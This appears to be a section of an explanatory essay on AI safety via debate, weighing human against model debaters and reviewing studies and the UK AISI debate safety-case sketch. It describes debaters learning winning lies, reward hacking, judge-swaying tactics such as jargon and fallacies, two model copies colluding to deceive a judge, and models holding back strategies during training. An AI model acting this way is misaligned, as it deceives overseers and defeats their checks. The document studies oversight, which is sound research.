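With models, an experimenter can also change one thing at a time. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models argue over which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. To test whether jargon sways judges, they kept one side's speeches word for word and had a model rewrite the other side's in technical or legalistic language. A person arguing the same case twice would remember the first attempt, and the second would differ in more than vocabulary.

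The strongest argument for using models is that training can search for dishonest strategies far more thoroughly than people can. Suppose a dishonest debater thinks of a particular winning lie in one debate in 1,000. The chance that it appears at least once in 154 debates is about 14 per cent. Even if it does, the experimenter sees only one more wrong verdict, and the debater may never use the lie again. Training runs through many more debates, and each time the lie wins, the model becomes more likely to repeat it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic learned to write long criticisms, although nobody told it that they would sway the judge.

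Experimenters get this advantage only if they train models to win debates when arguing for wrong answers. An ordinary commercial model has been trained to be honest, and may be worse at lying than a motivated student.

### What a human debater can still add

A debate between two models from 2026 is also a proxy for a debate between later, more capable ones, much as the students were a proxy for models. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, say the core difficulty is designing studies that imitate the future gap between people and superhuman systems. Hiding information from the judge does not reproduce a gap in reasoning or persuasion, and a weaker model as judge may follow arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise.

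Models are still the better proxy in one respect, because experimenters can repeat a test with each new generation and see which way the results are moving, while people supply only one level of skill. How well that trend predicts the next generation's results depends on an assumption Shah and colleagues make about AI progress in general, that there will be no large, sudden jumps in ability as long as inputs such as computing power grow gradually. If they are right, a test on this year's models gives some warning about next year's, but if a new model can suddenly argue in ways no earlier one could, its predecessors may be no better a guide than the students were.

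A second problem arises when the debaters and the judge are built from similar models. Michael and colleagues warn that such a judge may answer from what it already knows and pay little attention to the debate. Carro and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash, acting as judge, was right 93 per cent of the time before reading any arguments, probably because the facts were in its training data. A judge that already knows most of the answers gives the debaters little reason to argue well.

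Shared ignorance is worse, because no one in the debate will notice it. Suppose an opponent and a judge each miss a certain kind of flaw 10 per cent of the time. The flaw gets past both in 1 per cent of debates if their mistakes are independent, but in 10 per cent if they have exactly the same blind spots. At Bowman's 2023 talk, an audience member asked what would happen if both AI debaters were confidently wrong because they lacked the right theory. Bowman replied that the human judge would have to verify the evidence and the logic herself, not just prefer the better performance. A successful case would often have to be close to a proof, which would make some debates very long and expensive.

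A human debater with different training might notice what both models had missed, and would be less likely to cooperate with her opponent. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) notes that its version of debate assumes the two sides will oppose each other, and that advanced agents might instead work together to deceive the judge. Two copies of one model would be well placed to do this.

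But a human debater also has blind spots, and will share some of them with a human judge. If both find a fallacy convincing, neither will object to it. So when the judge is a person, an AI debater may add more variety than a second person would. The argument for keeping a human debater is stronger when models fill all the other roles.

People may also try strategies that training has missed. Once a model has found one reliable way to win, training does little to make it find others, and it may never come across a trick that an experienced lawyer would try first. Michael and colleagues recommend having people act as both debaters and judges to look for weaknesses in trained systems. For similar tests of an AI system's safeguards against misuse, Shah and colleagues suggest giving the attackers full knowledge of the safeguards, to make up for having less time than a real adversary, and keeping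 them separate from the people who built the safeguards, to avoid shared blind spots. Both suggestions would also work for debate.

### Debates between a person and a model

The easiest way to mix people and models is to have people lie against a model that argues for the truth, since current models will defend correct answers without special training. If the liars were as skilled as the New York students and judges were right more than 84 per cent of the time under the same rules, the model would be better than an honest student at answering people's lies. It might still fail against lies that only a trained model would find.

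The reverse design puts a model trained to argue for the false answer against an honest human expert. If judges still side with the expert, that is very good news, because a model that argues for the truth at least as well as the expert should also win. If the expert loses, the result is harder to interpret, because a better honest debater might have won. Experimenters could learn more by giving the lost debate to several experts and strong models and asking them to find the flaw. If they all know the conclusion is false but none can say where the argument goes wrong, the argument may be an obfuscated one.

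Short stories are too easy for this test, because anyone can become an expert on one in an hour. Bowman described a harder set of questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Specialists in the right subfield could answer them, but scientists from other fields did poorly even after searching the web for half an hour or more. Specialists could therefore defend the correct answers before a judge who needs their help.

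A third possibility is to hire people to attack a protocol after models have trained on it. They would play the dishonest side for weeks, practise against the honest model, try out arguments on the judge, and earn a bonus for each strategy that works. Average accuracy would not be a useful measure, because one reliable trick matters more than a hundred failed ones. But the most successful attacker may just have been lucky. Suppose 20 attackers each play ten debates, and each has the same 16 per cent chance of winning a debate that the New York liars had. The chance that at least one of them wins four or more is about 72 per cent. The experimenters should therefore test any promising strategy on new questions before concluding that it works.

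No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used any of these designs, although a small one could easily have escaped notice. The closest is the part of Carro and colleagues' study in which 105 people, after reading a debate, each discussed it with two models assigned to opposite answers. Everyone had three turns of up to 50 words. Participants' accuracy rose from 54 to 57 per cent after the discussion, a net gain of three people, which could easily be due to chance. In groups of people only, accuracy went from 63 to 62 per cent. No person had to defend an assigned answer against a model in either case, so the experiment can't show who would win.

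### What Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute ask for

Both organisations want more experiments with people, mainly as judges. Shah and colleagues repeat Irving and Askell's idea that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability, and they see a "key need" for experiments to test whether people are above it. They propose having models debate difficult coding problems or the accuracy of factual claims, with human experts as judges, and do not ask for more human debaters.

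UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, is more specific about what the evidence would have to show. Its 2025 paper *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this example, an AI company uses a system trained by debate to help with its own research. One copy answers the developers' questions, and another works alone in a data centre with no outside connection. The developers would have to defend four claims:

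1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers no more often than some small, known rate.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

UK AISI does not think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. Two of the gaps it identifies are exploration, which the first claim depends on, and good human input, which the second depends on.

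Human input is good if the judgments used in training reliably reward correct answers. Training would use a model that imitates human judges, so people must not make too many systematic errors, and the model must not add too many of its own. UK AISI is less concerned about random errors, because they should average out over many debates. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they go in the same direction every time, so debaters can learn to exploit them.

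UK AISI suggests using trial debates as evidence on the first part. In a subject such as mathematics, experimenters can compare human judges' verdicts with the right answers, though judges may do worse on questions where nobody can check the answer. In other subjects, experimenters can at least look for known biases. Nobody has yet established how much systematic error would be acceptable in a safety case.

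Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues ran a trial of this kind with four stories and four manipulations: jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, and anchoring (getting judges to rely too heavily on the first information they receive). Each of 369 people read one debate and decided which suspect was guilty. On average, a manipulation raised its side's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points (interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. None of the four had a statistically significant effect by itself. Only 30 per cent of participants correctly identified the side using a manipulation, and they chose that side less often than the other participants did.

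This is good evidence that people make systematic errors when they judge debates, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Before the experiment, the researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so a typical use of jargon might matter less. The opponent's speeches also stayed the same in every version, so it never replied to the manipulated wording. In a real debate, it could have pointed out the fallacy or explained the jargon. On the other hand, the researchers told the models which tactics to use, and a model trained to win might find better ones. They did not test debates in which both sides used the same tactic, where the effects might partly cancel out.

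The study also found that judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, with the truthful side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could simply mean that two of the mysteries were easier.

UK AISI hopes that better procedures can reduce human error, for instance by choosing the right number and type of judges. Carro and colleagues provide some support for this. When they combined people's verdicts within small groups, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 46 per cent before the debates to 65 per cent afterwards. But a quarter of the people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were wrong.

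All this evidence comes from debates between models, as does Rahman and colleagues' evidence on judges with prior beliefs about COVID-19. Debates between people are also relevant to this requirement because they show how well people judge when both sides argue hard. The New York result is encouraging, but the experiment did not test known biases or strong prior views, and its judges read whole debates about a story. In UK AISI's plan, the debaters break an argument into smaller and smaller claims, and the judge may see only the last one. Someone who follows a whole debate well could still miss a word whose meaning changes from one small claim to the next.

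The first of the four claims depends on exploration during training. It fails if a model held back winning strategies, so developers would need evidence that it did not. UK AISI says nobody knows how to get such evidence and expects researchers to need new ways of examining a model's internal workings. Another of its ideas is to hold one debater fixed and continue training its opponent. If the fixed debater's reward does not fall much, it was probably not holding back.

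A debate between two people can't show what a model has left untried. Hired attackers could provide some evidence that training had missed something, but not that it had been thorough. They could provide it by finding a simple lie that reliably beat the honest model and that the trained liar had never used. The lie would have to win with the judge the developers used in training, because otherwise training would not have rewarded it. Even then, the developers would not know whether the model had avoided the lie on purpose or had never come across it.
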